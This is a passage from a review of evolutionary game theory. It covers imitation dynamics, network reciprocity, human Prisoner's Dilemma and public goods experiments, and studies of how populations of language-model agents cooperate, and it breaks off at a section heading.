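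Frequent mutation doesn't necessarily end the cycling. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* studies the same three strategies in ten-round games, with TFT's payoff slightly reduced because it has to remember the last move. In an infinite population with enough mutation, the strategies' shares settle at a fixed mixture. In a simulated population of 10,000, random fluctuations kept moving the shares away from that mixture, and ALLC, ALLD and TFT kept rising and falling in irregular waves. The waves were faster under the Fermi rule than under the three other copying rules tested.

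### Why no strategy wins for good

TFT is vulnerable because a strategy with the same payoff can replace it by luck. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, call such replacements stepping stones and note that they are always possible unless players sometimes make mistakes. Mistakes create payoff differences between strategies that otherwise behave alike. For example, if win-stay, lose-shift accidentally defects against ALLC, it keeps defecting and earns more, so ALLC can't drift into its population.

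A larger set of strategies gives a population more intermediate strategies through which it can leave an equilibrium. According to García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, every equilibrium of the repeated game can be undone by some sequence of mutants. If the set of possible strategies is unlimited, populations wander between more and less cooperative equilibria.

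In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) explored how much cooperation such wandering produces. Mutants could play any strategy that a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, can carry out. With repetition alone, the population swung endlessly between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more common.

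They then added assortment, which means that players who use the same strategy meet more often than they would by chance. A small amount of assortment, combined with repetition, was enough for high cooperation, and the successful strategies were conditional.

The running example suggests why so little assortment is needed. A rare TFT player among defectors earns more than they do if just 5% of its games are with other TFT players, because it gains 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 from those games and loses 0.095 in the rest. A rare defector among ALLC players earns less than they do only if more than a third of its games are with other defectors. A little assortment therefore still lets defectors replace ALLC players, but makes it much easier for TFT players to replace defectors.

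In this theory, assortment is a single number, but on a network it arises from copying and depends on the update rule. For Fermi players on a sparse regular network, the derivation above gives the same asymmetry. TFT can grow from a pair, ALLD still beats ALLC, and ALLC still replaces TFT only by drift. The network should therefore shorten the phases of defection, most noticeably at large β, where ALLD lasts longest.

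### Longer memory on any network

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, derived conditions for cooperation among strategies of any memory length on any network. Instead of the Fermi rule, they used a rule in which a random player copies the strategy of one of its neighbours, with a probability that rises with link strength and the exponential of the neighbour's payoff, so the neighbours compete with one another as in death-birth updating. They assumed weak selection and rare mutation, and said that cooperation emerges if players cooperate more than half the time in the long run.

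Let τ be the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs on a given network in the one-shot game. If players repeat the game endlessly without mistakes, and all the deterministic strategies of a type compete, the required ratio becomes

(5τ + 1)/(τ + 5) for reactive strategies, and (529τ + 239)/(239τ + 529) for memory-one strategies.

For 100 players, these formulas give:

| Network | One-shot game | Reactive strategies | Memory-one strategies |
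|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, degree 4 | 4.26 | 2.41 | 1.61 |
| Regular, degree 10 | 12.25 | 3.61 | 1.94 |
| Complete graph | never | 5.26 | 2.25 |

Repetition helps cooperation on every network, and it helps most on the networks that support cooperation least on their own. With memory-one strategies, the benefit required for cooperation is only about 40% higher on the complete graph than on a graph of degree 4.

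Fermi imitation would give different numbers. With selection this weak, the result depends only on the difference, for each pair of strategies, between the chances that each displaces the other. For pairwise comparison, Allen and Nowak's result implies that a network that looks the same from every position changes all these differences by a common factor. Fermi players on such a network should therefore need the same ratios as on the complete graph, 5.26 and 2.25, at any degree. Sparse links could help only under stronger selection, where the size of each chance of displacement also matters.

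Mistakes weaken the results further. For deterministic reactive strategies, any error rate above zero removes the benefit of repetition, so the requirement returns to τ. Memory-one strategies keep an advantage at low error rates, but frequent errors make repetition harmful.

Sun and colleagues also found that longer memory supports more cooperation when the game is likely to continue. Earlier work had suggested that long memory gives no advantage in a contest between two players. It can help in a population because a strategy there has to do well against many others, including copies of itself. In short games, shorter memories did better because there was too little history to use.

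### Learning without copying

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) studied players who never copy one another. Each of 2,500 players had a reactive strategy (p, q), played everyone else, and then shifted p and q slightly in the direction that would raise its own payoff fastest. A learning rate set the size of the shift.

An additional act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c but returns b(p − q) on average, where p − q is how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Cooperating more therefore raises the player's payoff only if p − q is greater than c/b, which was one half in the main simulations.

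The players started with strategies spread evenly over all values of p and q. When everyone had the same learning rate, the population ended at always defect (ALLD). When learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average, it ended at generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), with nearly the highest payoffs possible.

Cooperation recovered because some players learned slowly. At first the average partner hardly responded to cooperation, so everyone gained by lowering both p and q. Fast learners soon reached ALLD. Slow learners still had a high p by then, and among defectors p hardly affects a player's payoff, because it applies only after a partner has cooperated. They kept lowering q but left p almost unchanged, and so became TFT players. Once there were enough of them, cooperating was advantageous again, and the other players moved to TFT and then to GTFT. The rise in q stops at 1 − c/b,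 because p − q then equals c/b and a partner earns the same whether it cooperates or defects.

Wolfe and Plotkin contrast this outcome with payoff-biased imitation, which cycles among ALLD, TFT and ALLC and never settles. They took that result from earlier models and did not simulate imitation themselves. Those models differ from theirs in both the strategy set and the learning rule, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of copying. Adding a little random noise to the updates of equally fast learners also produced a GTFT-like state, so varied learning rates are not the only way to reach cooperation.

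The effect was less reliable in small populations. With 10 players, runs with the same settings could end either way, while with 1,000 the outcome was nearly certain. Every player met every other, so the study doesn't show what would happen on a sparse network, where each learner would face only a few partners, perhaps none of them a slow learner.

### Groups of more than two

In a pairwise game, a reciprocator can stop cooperating with just the one neighbour who defected, but in a group game such as a public goods game, withholding its contribution hurts the other contributors as well as the defector.

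Suppose groups of g players form at random from a large population and repeat this game, with contributions of 1 and a pot that grows by a factor r. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone contributed in the round before. One defector in the group therefore ends all cooperation after the first round. If x is the share of reciprocators in the population and all other players are ALLD, reciprocators earn more when

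δ(r − 1)x^(g−1) > (1 − δ)(1 − r/g)

The left side is what reciprocators gain in later rounds, multiplied by the chance that all g − 1 other members are reciprocators too. The right side is what they lose by contributing in the first round. For g = 2 and r = 1.5, this is the donation game from the example with all payoffs divided by four. The table shows the share of reciprocators needed at δ = 0.9.

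| Group size | Pot grows by 1.5 | Each unit returns 0.75 to every member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | 63% | 32% |
| 10 | 83% | 55% |

In the first column, the return on a contribution shrinks as the group grows. In the second column, the pot is more productive in larger groups, which removes that effect, but reciprocity still becomes much harder to establish.

More tolerant reciprocators don't solve the problem. If they keep contributing despite one defector, that defector earns r(g − 1)/g in every round, while members of a group without defectors earn r − 1. The difference, 1 − r/g, is positive in every such dilemma, so a rare defector spreads among tolerant reciprocators.

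*Perceptual Rationality* (2025) uses the replicator equation to compare public goods games in groups of three, four and five, where players decide whether to contribute based on how they perceive the public good. It traces the effect of group size to the same difficulty: in larger groups, players find it harder to respond to defectors without withholding cooperation from those inclined to contribute.

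Mean degree therefore has an additional effect in group games. A player who plays six neighbours in pairs can end any one of those relationships without ending the others, but if all seven play as a single group, one defector can ruin the relationship for everyone.

On a complete graph, the whole population plays in one group, so reciprocators and defectors always share the same pot. Defectors earn 1 more than reciprocators in the first round and the same in all later rounds, and there is no separate group of reciprocators that could out-earn them. With 100 players, β = 1, payoffs measured per round and rare mutation, a population that can switch between the two strategies spends about 1/20,000 of its time reciprocating. In the pairwise game, the three-strategy population spent 82% of its time at TFT.

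## Do people copy in this way on networks?

Experimenters have tested these models with people in place of the simulated players. Participants play a Prisoner's Dilemma for money with a few neighbours. In most experiments, they see after each round what every neighbour did and earned. They usually choose one action per round for all their neighbours, so, as in a public goods game, they cannot retaliate against one defector alone.

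### Measuring the copying curve

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges, so everyone had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, in units of ten cents, with ten cents added to every payoff. In 15 groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other ten, everyone moved to a random position after each round, so clusters could not last.

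The standard rule, in which each person compares themselves with a randomly chosen neighbour, is hard to fit to data because an observer can't tell which neighbour that was. Traulsen and colleagues instead compared each person with the highest earner among the neighbours who had acted differently. The probability of switching to that neighbour's action rose with their lead in payoff, and the Fermi function fitted best at β = 1.20 ± 0.25, with payoffs in euros. At that value, a lead of €0.40 gives a switching probability of 0.62, and the largest possible lead, €1.60, gives 0.87. Using the average lead of all the neighbours who had acted differently gave nearly the same β, 1.15.

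The estimate of β depends on the payoff scale. If c is 1 instead of €0.10, the same behaviour corresponds to β = 0.12 with summed payoffs. Setting β = 1 in such a game to match these participants makes selection about eight times too strong. Many simulations use β = 10 with a difference of 1 between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. On that scale, the human value is 0.24, about 40 times smaller. Still, Traulsen and colleagues consider selection among their participants too strong for weak-selection results to always be reliable. The participants therefore fall between weak and strong selection, the two cases that theorists understand best.

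Fitting a single curve to all players also obscures a difference between cooperators and defectors. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the two groups separately and found that, when a player's best-earning neighbour with the opposite strategy earned the same as the player, cooperators switched with probability 0.53 and defectors with probability 0.31. These participants therefore preferred defection even when payoffs were equal, which the Fermi function and the proof of the cooperation ceiling both rule out.

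### Changes that copying cannot explain

Traulsen and colleagues also checked how often participants did what the highest earner in their neighbourhood, themselves included, had done in the previous round. At the start, 38% of choices did not fit this rule. That share then fell by about 4% of its value per round, which leaves about 15% in the last round.

The 62% overstates how much people imitated, because someone who picks one of two actions at random will match the best earner half the time. In the simulation that Traulsen and colleagues fitted to the data, imitation accounted for 24% of the first choices and about 70% of those in the last round, and the rest were random. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, still cite the 62% as the share of choices due to imitation.

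Spontaneous changes are easiest to see when all four neighbours have done the same as the participant, because the participant then has nobody different to copy. Defectors in this position switched to cooperation 25% of the time, across 1,400 cases. Cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time, though this figure is based on only 45 cases. Modellers usually assume that such changes are rare.

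Clusters of cooperators cannot last if each member defects with probability 0.28. A participant and four neighbours who all cooperate in one round would all cooperate in the next only 19% of the time. Cooperation began at about 70% and declined whether neighbours were fixed or reshuffled, and the fixed lattice gave no significant advantage. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated imitation with the fitted rate of random choice, fixed and reshuffled neighbours again gave almost the same result.

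*The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a reply to this study, suggests that participants may have switched strategies so often because switching earned them more. In its simulations of the same game, players who sometimes changed strategy at random earned more over 25 rounds than players who never did. The reply also argues that 25 rounds may be too few. In a version with self-play, average payoffs recovered only after about 40 rounds, so the reply recommends at least 60. Some later experiments of about 50 rounds, close to this length, still found low cooperation.

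### The same behaviour with fixed and changing neighbours

In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed data from the same 400 participants, so their results are not an independent replication. They tested whether people change strategy differently when their neighbours stay the same, and found no significant difference in cooperation, in the response to payoff gaps or in the rate of spontaneous change. Median earnings were €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with reshuffled ones. This is surprising, because participants with fixed neighbours could remember what each had done, while the others knew nothing about the people they would meet next.

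Grujić and colleagues also found a problem with measuring imitation. About 75% of choices matched the previous action of the best-earning neighbour, but that neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, looked like an imitator. To correct for this, they kept each participant's choices and assigned the neighbourhoods at random, 10,000 times. Choices matched only slightly more often with the real neighbourhoods than with the random ones, though the difference was significant. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010) reports the same kind of test on a 13 × 13 lattice. More than 70% of actions there looked like imitation of the best earner, but the excess over chance was not significant.

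Grujić and colleagues then simulated the fitted rules, including on much larger lattices. A fixed lattice helped cooperators only under unconditional imitation without spontaneous changes. Under the fitted Fermi rule, cooperation was the same with fixed and reshuffled neighbours. The lack of a lattice advantage is therefore not evidence against Fermi imitation, and it agrees with the low threshold that Szabó and colleagues found for cooperators on a square lattice.

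### Experiments that varied the network

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, gave each player five neighbours and varied how the links were arranged. Groups of 24 people, recruited online, played ten rounds on one of five networks, ranging from four separate fully linked groups of six to a random regular graph. In each round, everyone received 10 points and decided how many to contribute to a pool shared with their neighbours. Across 23 sessions, contributions declined in the same way on all five networks, with no significant difference between networks in any round.

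This is weak evidence about payoff-based copying, because participants saw their neighbours' contributions but not their earnings. It is better evidence against the idea that triangles help people sustain cooperation, because the share of a player's neighbour pairs that were linked ranged from 9% to 100% with no visible effect on cooperation.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2007, the economist Alessandra Cassar compared groups of 18 on a ring, a ring with some links moved, and a random network with unequal degrees, all with a mean degree of 4. Cooperation was lowest on the ring with moved links. Suri and Watts attribute the difference to the first rounds, before the network could have had any effect, because groups that cooperated more at the start tended to keep cooperating more.

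The largest test of unequal degrees is by Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They placed 625 people on a 25 × 25 lattice and 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 units, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and anyone who faced a defector got nothing. Over 51 rounds, cooperation on both networks fell quickly from about 60% to 40%, then slowly to about 30%. The same people then played 59 rounds with reshuffled neighbours, with cooperation starting at the low level it had already reached.

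Both results are to be expected under the Fermi rule. With payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation earns 1, the temptation payoff was 1.43, well above the limit of about 1.08 that simulations give for the square lattice. On the unequal network, participants saw their neighbours' average payoff per link, and in the models hubs lose most of their advantage when players compare averages. An experiment in which people see total earnings could turn out differently.

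Who occupies the hubs, the positions with many links, may also matter. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (2025) used ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The experimenters first identified responders who insisted on fair offers. Proposers made fairer offers when these responders held the hubs. Similarly, in Pereda and Muller's simulations, cooperation tended to end up high if the hubs started as cooperators. But the experiment did not test whether people copy others based on payoff.

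### When a fixed network did help

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) found the advantage that the other experiments had not found. Participants were arranged in a ring and could pay a cost c of 10 points per neighbour to give each one b points. In a laboratory experiment, 109 people played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high and stable when neighbours were fixed and declined when the experimenters reshuffled them. The groups were small, at about eight people each, and the difference in cooperation in the second half of the game was only moderately significant (p = 0.039).

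Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online for 15-round games, with two, four or six neighbours and b/c of 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation stabilised when b/c was greater than the number of neighbours, k, and kept falling otherwise. In the games where it stabilised, cooperators had clearly more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Reshuffling the neighbours in these games removed the stabilising effect.

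Spontaneous defection was also rarer in the favourable games, where cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other games. At 5.1%, five neighbouring cooperators would all cooperate again in the next round 77% of the time, compared with 19% at the rate Traulsen and colleagues measured. Rand and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants switched so often because they correctly judged that cooperation would not last in their game.

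The condition b/c > k comes from death-birth updating in a very large population. Rand and colleagues attribute the disagreement to b/c being too low to meet this condition in most of the earlier experiments. But Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, chose payoffs that met it, with b/c = 5 on a 4 × 4 lattice, and expected cooperation of 45% to 60%. Cooperation fell from 50% to between 30% and 40%, and defectors earned significantly more. They conclude that the condition may need revision.

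The small groups may explain this failure. The exact death-birth threshold for N players is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which is 7 for 16 players with four neighbours, so a ratio of 5 is too low. The table applies the formula to each experiment on a regular network. For games other than donation games, b/c is the equivalent ratio that Rand and colleagues use.

| Experiment | Group size | Neighbours | b/c | Exact threshold | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
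|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | declined |
| Suri and Watts, random regular graph | 24 | 5 | 2.67 | 7.9 | declined |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | fell to 30–40% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.0 | fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | about 3 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | stable |
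| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | stable |

Only the large lattice contradicts the formula. Rand and colleagues point out that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once and that their participants were high-school students, who may have experimented more. Frequent experimenting raises the threshold. A further experiment, reported in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* (Li, Jusup and colleagues, 2018), supports the positive result. It also compared fixed and reshuffled neighbours over 50 rounds. A cluster of cooperators survived on the fixed network, while defectors prevailed in the reshuffled group, according to Hokkaido University's summary, *Is punishment as effective as we think?*

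The agreement with the formula does not show that people copy by the Fermi rule, as an example on the ring illustrates. Suppose b is 60 points, each participant has two neighbours, and a long row of cooperators borders a long row of defectors. The last cooperator earns 60 − 20 = 40 points, and the defector beside it earns 60. If either compares itself with the other, the Fermi rule makes defection more likely to spread than cooperation, for any β above zero.

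Under death-birth updating, a player instead chooses which of its two neighbours to copy. The defector at the border has a cooperating neighbour with 40 points and a defecting one with none, so cooperation is likely to spread to it. The cooperator next to it has a cooperating neighbour with 100 points and a defecting one with 60, so it probably stays a cooperator. If copying produced the stable cooperation, people were comparing their neighbours with one another rather than with themselves.

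All these networks were fixed. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that cooperation also stayed high when participants could often change their links, because they dropped defectors and sought out cooperators.

### Do people respond to earnings or to actions?

People may not copy successful neighbours at all. Many are conditional cooperators, who cooperate more when others do. In the 2012 reanalysis, participants who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had, as if to exploit them. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

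Suri and Watts tested conditional cooperation directly by replacing four of the 24 people with computer players that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. The other participants contributed more when the computer players contributed everything and less when they contributed nothing. But people with two fully cooperating computer neighbours contributed less than people with one, and the computer players' effect did not reach their neighbours' neighbours. Conditional cooperation spreads defection as well as cooperation, which may be why the arrangement of the links made so little difference.

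Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the largest payoff difference in a person's neighbourhood did not predict that person's next action, although earnings were shown on the screen. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared three lattice experiments in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014). They found no significant evidence that people copied the best earner or used pairwise comparison rules, which include the Fermi rule, but all three data sets supported moody conditional cooperation.

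These analyses cannot easily separate the two explanations, because defectors usually earn the most. A cooperator who defects after meeting several defectors may be copying their success or responding to their behaviour. Grujić and Lenaerts separated the two with an experiment in which 144 people played 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. Each player earned 5 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and when a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 6 and the cooperator 0. Five groups saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and four groups saw only the actions.

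When the payoff gap was zero, participants changed their action about 29% of the time, whether or not they could see earnings. When a neighbour was 10 points ahead, the fitted rate was 44% for people who could see earnings and 35% for people who could not. Seeing earnings therefore made people respond more strongly to payoff gaps, as payoff-based copying requires.

The fitted slope, which plays the role of β, was 0.064 per point when earnings were visible and 0.026 when they were hidden. With c = 1 in this game, the first value is about half of the 0.12 from the earlier experiment. The second should be zero if only visible earnings mattered. People who could not see the earnings gap still responded to something correlated with it, perhaps their own low earnings or the number of defectors around them. About two fifths of the apparent response to payoffs may therefore not be payoff comparison.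 Traulsen and colleagues had no hidden-earnings condition, so their β may be too high for the same reason.

The very small p-values also overstate the evidence for a difference between the conditions, because the analysis treats every decision as a separate data point, although each person made 50 decisions and only nine groups took part. Overall cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between the conditions. Grujić and Lenaerts add that seeing a large gap may provoke an emotional reaction rather than a decision to imitate.

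People could also learn from their own earnings, without copying anyone. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017) simulates players who adjust their behaviour by trial and error. With two neighbours and b/c = 6, they cooperated more on a fixed network than on a reshuffled one. With b/c = 2, the difference disappeared. Both results match the experiments. In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014), simulated players were moody conditional cooperators who revised how strongly they responded to their neighbours. Of the revision rules compared, only reinforcement learning reproduced all the experimental outcomes.

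Rand and colleagues offer a simpler reason why b/c > k might matter to people who never copy. Cooperating costs kc in total and each cooperating neighbour gives back b, so when b > kc, one cooperating neighbour is enough to leave a cooperator better off than if everyone defected. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would keep cooperating in the same games that favour cooperation under death-birth updating. An experiment cannot distinguish this behaviour from copying by cooperation levels alone, so it would have to vary which neighbours' earnings a participant can see while keeping b, c and k the same.

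## What happens when the players are AI agents?

Some models apply the Fermi rule to the people who use or develop AI agents. These people see how well others' AI systems are doing and switch to a more successful set-up, while the systems themselves copy nobody. In other studies, the agents occupy the nodes of a network and decide what to do after each round based on their training. Nobody programs these agents to follow the Fermi function, so researchers have to measure whether they copy successful neighbours and how strongly.

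### Users who copy a successful assistant

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) modelled users who copy one another. They asked three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy for a repeated game in words and then turn the description into a short program. Half of the prompts asked for a Collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a Selfish one. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game. Only the programs played the games, so simulating hundreds of players took little computation.

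Each of the three games lasts 20 rounds, and players see how many others cooperated but not who. In the public goods game, the pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group gives up 1. In the resource game, players share a stock that regrows, and each player harvests either with restraint or at twice that rate. If everyone harvests at the higher rate while the stock is full, nothing is left for later rounds.

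The population consists of 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user's assistant plays at least four games in randomly drawn groups. The user then compares payoffs with a random other user and copies that user's model and attitude with the Fermi probability at β = 1. The copier draws a new program from those that the same model wrote under the same attitude, rather than taking the other user's program. Copying a model and attitude is more realistic than copying a strategy seen only in action, because users can easily tell each other which assistant they use and what they asked it to do. With probability 0.25%, a user's model or attitude changes at random.

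Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations each for every game and group size. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Users with a Collective assistant | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
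| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, this measure of welfare equals the share of moves that were contributions, so assistants in groups of 64 contributed 4% of the time. Their 23% in the collective-risk game is no better than the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody ever contributes. That score is above zero because the worst possible outcome is to contribute and just miss the threshold.

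Random copying would leave half of the users with Collective assistants and half with Selfish ones. Collective assistants exceeded that share only in the resource game with groups of four, and much of the high welfare there came from the choice of model. About 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two attitudes, and even Gemini's Selfish programs rarely exhausted the resource in small groups. In groups of 64, Selfish programs by GPT-5.4 Mini took over 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game.

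Selection was weaker than β = 1 suggests because Willis and colleagues scaled payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so even the largest possible lead gives a copying probability of only 0.73. In the public goods game, a player who always defects has a scaled payoff 0.5 higher than one who always contributes in the same groups of four, and 0.34 higher in groups of 64. A contributor who compares itself with that defector copies it with probability 0.62 in groups of four and 0.58 in groups of 64. A larger lead within each group therefore does not explain why selfishness won in large groups.

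A more likely cause is that small groups differ more from one another. If half of all users choose Collective assistants, one in 16 groups of four has only Collective assistants, and its members can earn more than Selfish users elsewhere. A group of 64 almost never has only Collective assistants. Members of larger groups also had less reason to cooperate, since a contributor got back 0.5 of each unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The experiment cannot separate these two causes.

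The contrast between small and large groups remained at β = 0.25 and β = 4, although stronger selection generally lowered the Collective share. Raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 changed little.

Every user in this model could copy every other, so the model does not test a sparse network. If users copied only a few contacts but groups still formed at random, the network would probably change little except the speed of learning, as in the simulations by Zino and colleagues. The network could affect the outcome more if assistants also played mainly with the assistants of their users' contacts.

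### Comparing within a group and between groups

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) has language models make every move and uses the Fermi rule to calculate which model would spread. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability p. An equal split requires 20 units from each player, which leaves the group better off on average than contributing nothing if p is above one half.

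The five models tested hardly responded to the level of risk, p. Four of them contributed about 20 at every positive risk level, and four of the five contributed even at p = 0, when contributing protected nothing. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of these zero-risk contributions. Several models correctly identified which option had the higher payoff at a given risk, but still played the same way. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the human groups reached the target at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1. If models adapt this little during play, a population of them adapts mainly when its users or developers replace one model with another.

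Huynh and colleagues studied this replacement by measuring each model's payoff alongside every other model, for every split of the six seats, and then applying the Fermi rule with β = 1 and rare mutation. In a population of six, all playing at one table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. At p = 0.9, the selected groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly drawn tables, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

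A simplified version of the two models' behaviour explains the reversal. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 in almost every round, or 20 in total. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last, or 18 in total. A table with even one Qwen player misses the target. At p = 0.9, a Gemini player's expected payoff at that table is 2, a tenth of the 20 units it has left, and a Qwen player's is 2.2. If these six players are the whole population, Qwen is 0.2 ahead in any mix of the two models, although six Gemini players would have kept 20 each.

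Adding a seventh agent changes the ranking. With six Gemini players and one Qwen player, each Gemini player has a one in six chance of drawing a table without the Qwen player. Its expected payoff is 5, compared with 2.2 for the Qwen player. With 30 agents, each Gemini player's expected payoff is 16.9. This is consistent with the calculation using measured payoffs, in which the favoured model changed at seven or eight agents. The real gaps are smaller because tables with five Gemini players and one Qwen player still reached the target in 11 of 30 games.

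The same mechanism probably contributes to both results, although group size stayed at six here and Willis and colleagues varied it. Payoff comparison favours the lowest contributor when the two players share a pot, but it can favour cooperative groups when their payoffs come from different pots. On a sparse network, the outcome would depend on whether users' assistants are in the same groups as their contacts' assistants. If the network linked only members of the same group, all comparisons would resemble those between players who share a pot.

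The favoured models in Huynh and colleagues' calculation stayed the same under stronger selection and in larger populations, but changed under weak selection or when one candidate model was removed. The ranking is therefore specific to the five models and one prompt tested, while the lowest contributor's advantage within a table follows from the game's payoffs.

### Fixed agents among players who copy

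Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, apply the Fermi rule to a network that includes AI agents. These agents are zealots, meaning that other players can copy them but they never change their own strategy. "AI" here means only that the agents' behaviour is fixed in advance, and no language model is involved.

The 900 players choose among deceiving, telling the truth, and telling the truth while investigating others. With the payoffs in the main simulations, a deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller, an investigator gains 0.15 from a deceiver, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 from an investigator, because checking lowers the investigator's payoff. The other player loses the same amount in each case. The game is therefore like rock-paper-scissors, and at these payoffs the three strategies kept cycling on all the networks.

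Adding truth-telling zealots made the other players more deceptive over a broad range of zealot numbers, because deceivers could always exploit the zealots. Investigator zealots reduced deception and increased truth-telling. The table shows the largest effect on each network, as a share of the players who could change strategy.

| Network | Peak deception with truth-telling zealots | Zealots at that peak | Peak truth-telling with investigator zealots | Zealots at that peak |
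|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 85% | 13% | 66% | 29% |
| Scale-free, mean degree about 4 | 89% | 2% | 74% | 1% |
| Complete graph | 70% | 30% | 80% | 20% |

Adding zealots beyond these points weakened the effect. On the lattice, the effect peaked when zealots had nearly eliminated one of the three strategies among the other players. Adding still more eliminated another strategy, which left fewer players using the one that had benefited.

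The comparison between networks is less reliable. Players summed their payoffs and used K = 0.1 throughout, so selection was about 225 times stronger on the complete graph, where each player has 899 games, than on the lattice, where each has four. This may partly explain the shift of the peaks. On the scale-free network, 1% of the population is only nine zealots, so chance determines whether one of them lands on a hub, and 20 runs per setting may not average that out well. Song and colleagues also checked Erdős–Rényi graphs and report the same qualitative patterns.

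### The same network with different models

In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches. They first simulated a public goods game with Fermi copying, in which a social norm could also spread between pairs of players or within groups of three or five. More than 89% of players cooperated in every condition. When 5% of the population held the norm at the start, it reached about 91% of players through pairs but under 2% through groups. When 15% held it at the start, it reached 97% through groups of three. Because the groups adopted the norm by majority rule, the simulation changed both how players adopt it and how they are linked.

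Lu and colleagues then replaced the simulated players with 22 language models, which discussed a norm in pairs, in a star, in groups of three or in groups of five. Within each arrangement, their measure of how evenly members took part was almost identical for every model, which is unsurprising because the protocol decided who talked to whom. Adoption of the norm, however, ranged from almost none with GLM-5 to almost universal with GPT-5.4 under identical conditions. It is therefore hard to predict the result from the network without also knowing the type of player.

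The networks that agents form themselves may also differ greatly from random graphs. Lu and colleagues found that on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026, a few agents took part in a very large share of the discussions, while 93.5% of posts received no reply. Such a network is much closer to a collection of star graphs than to an Erdős–Rényi graph.

### Language models in the human experiments

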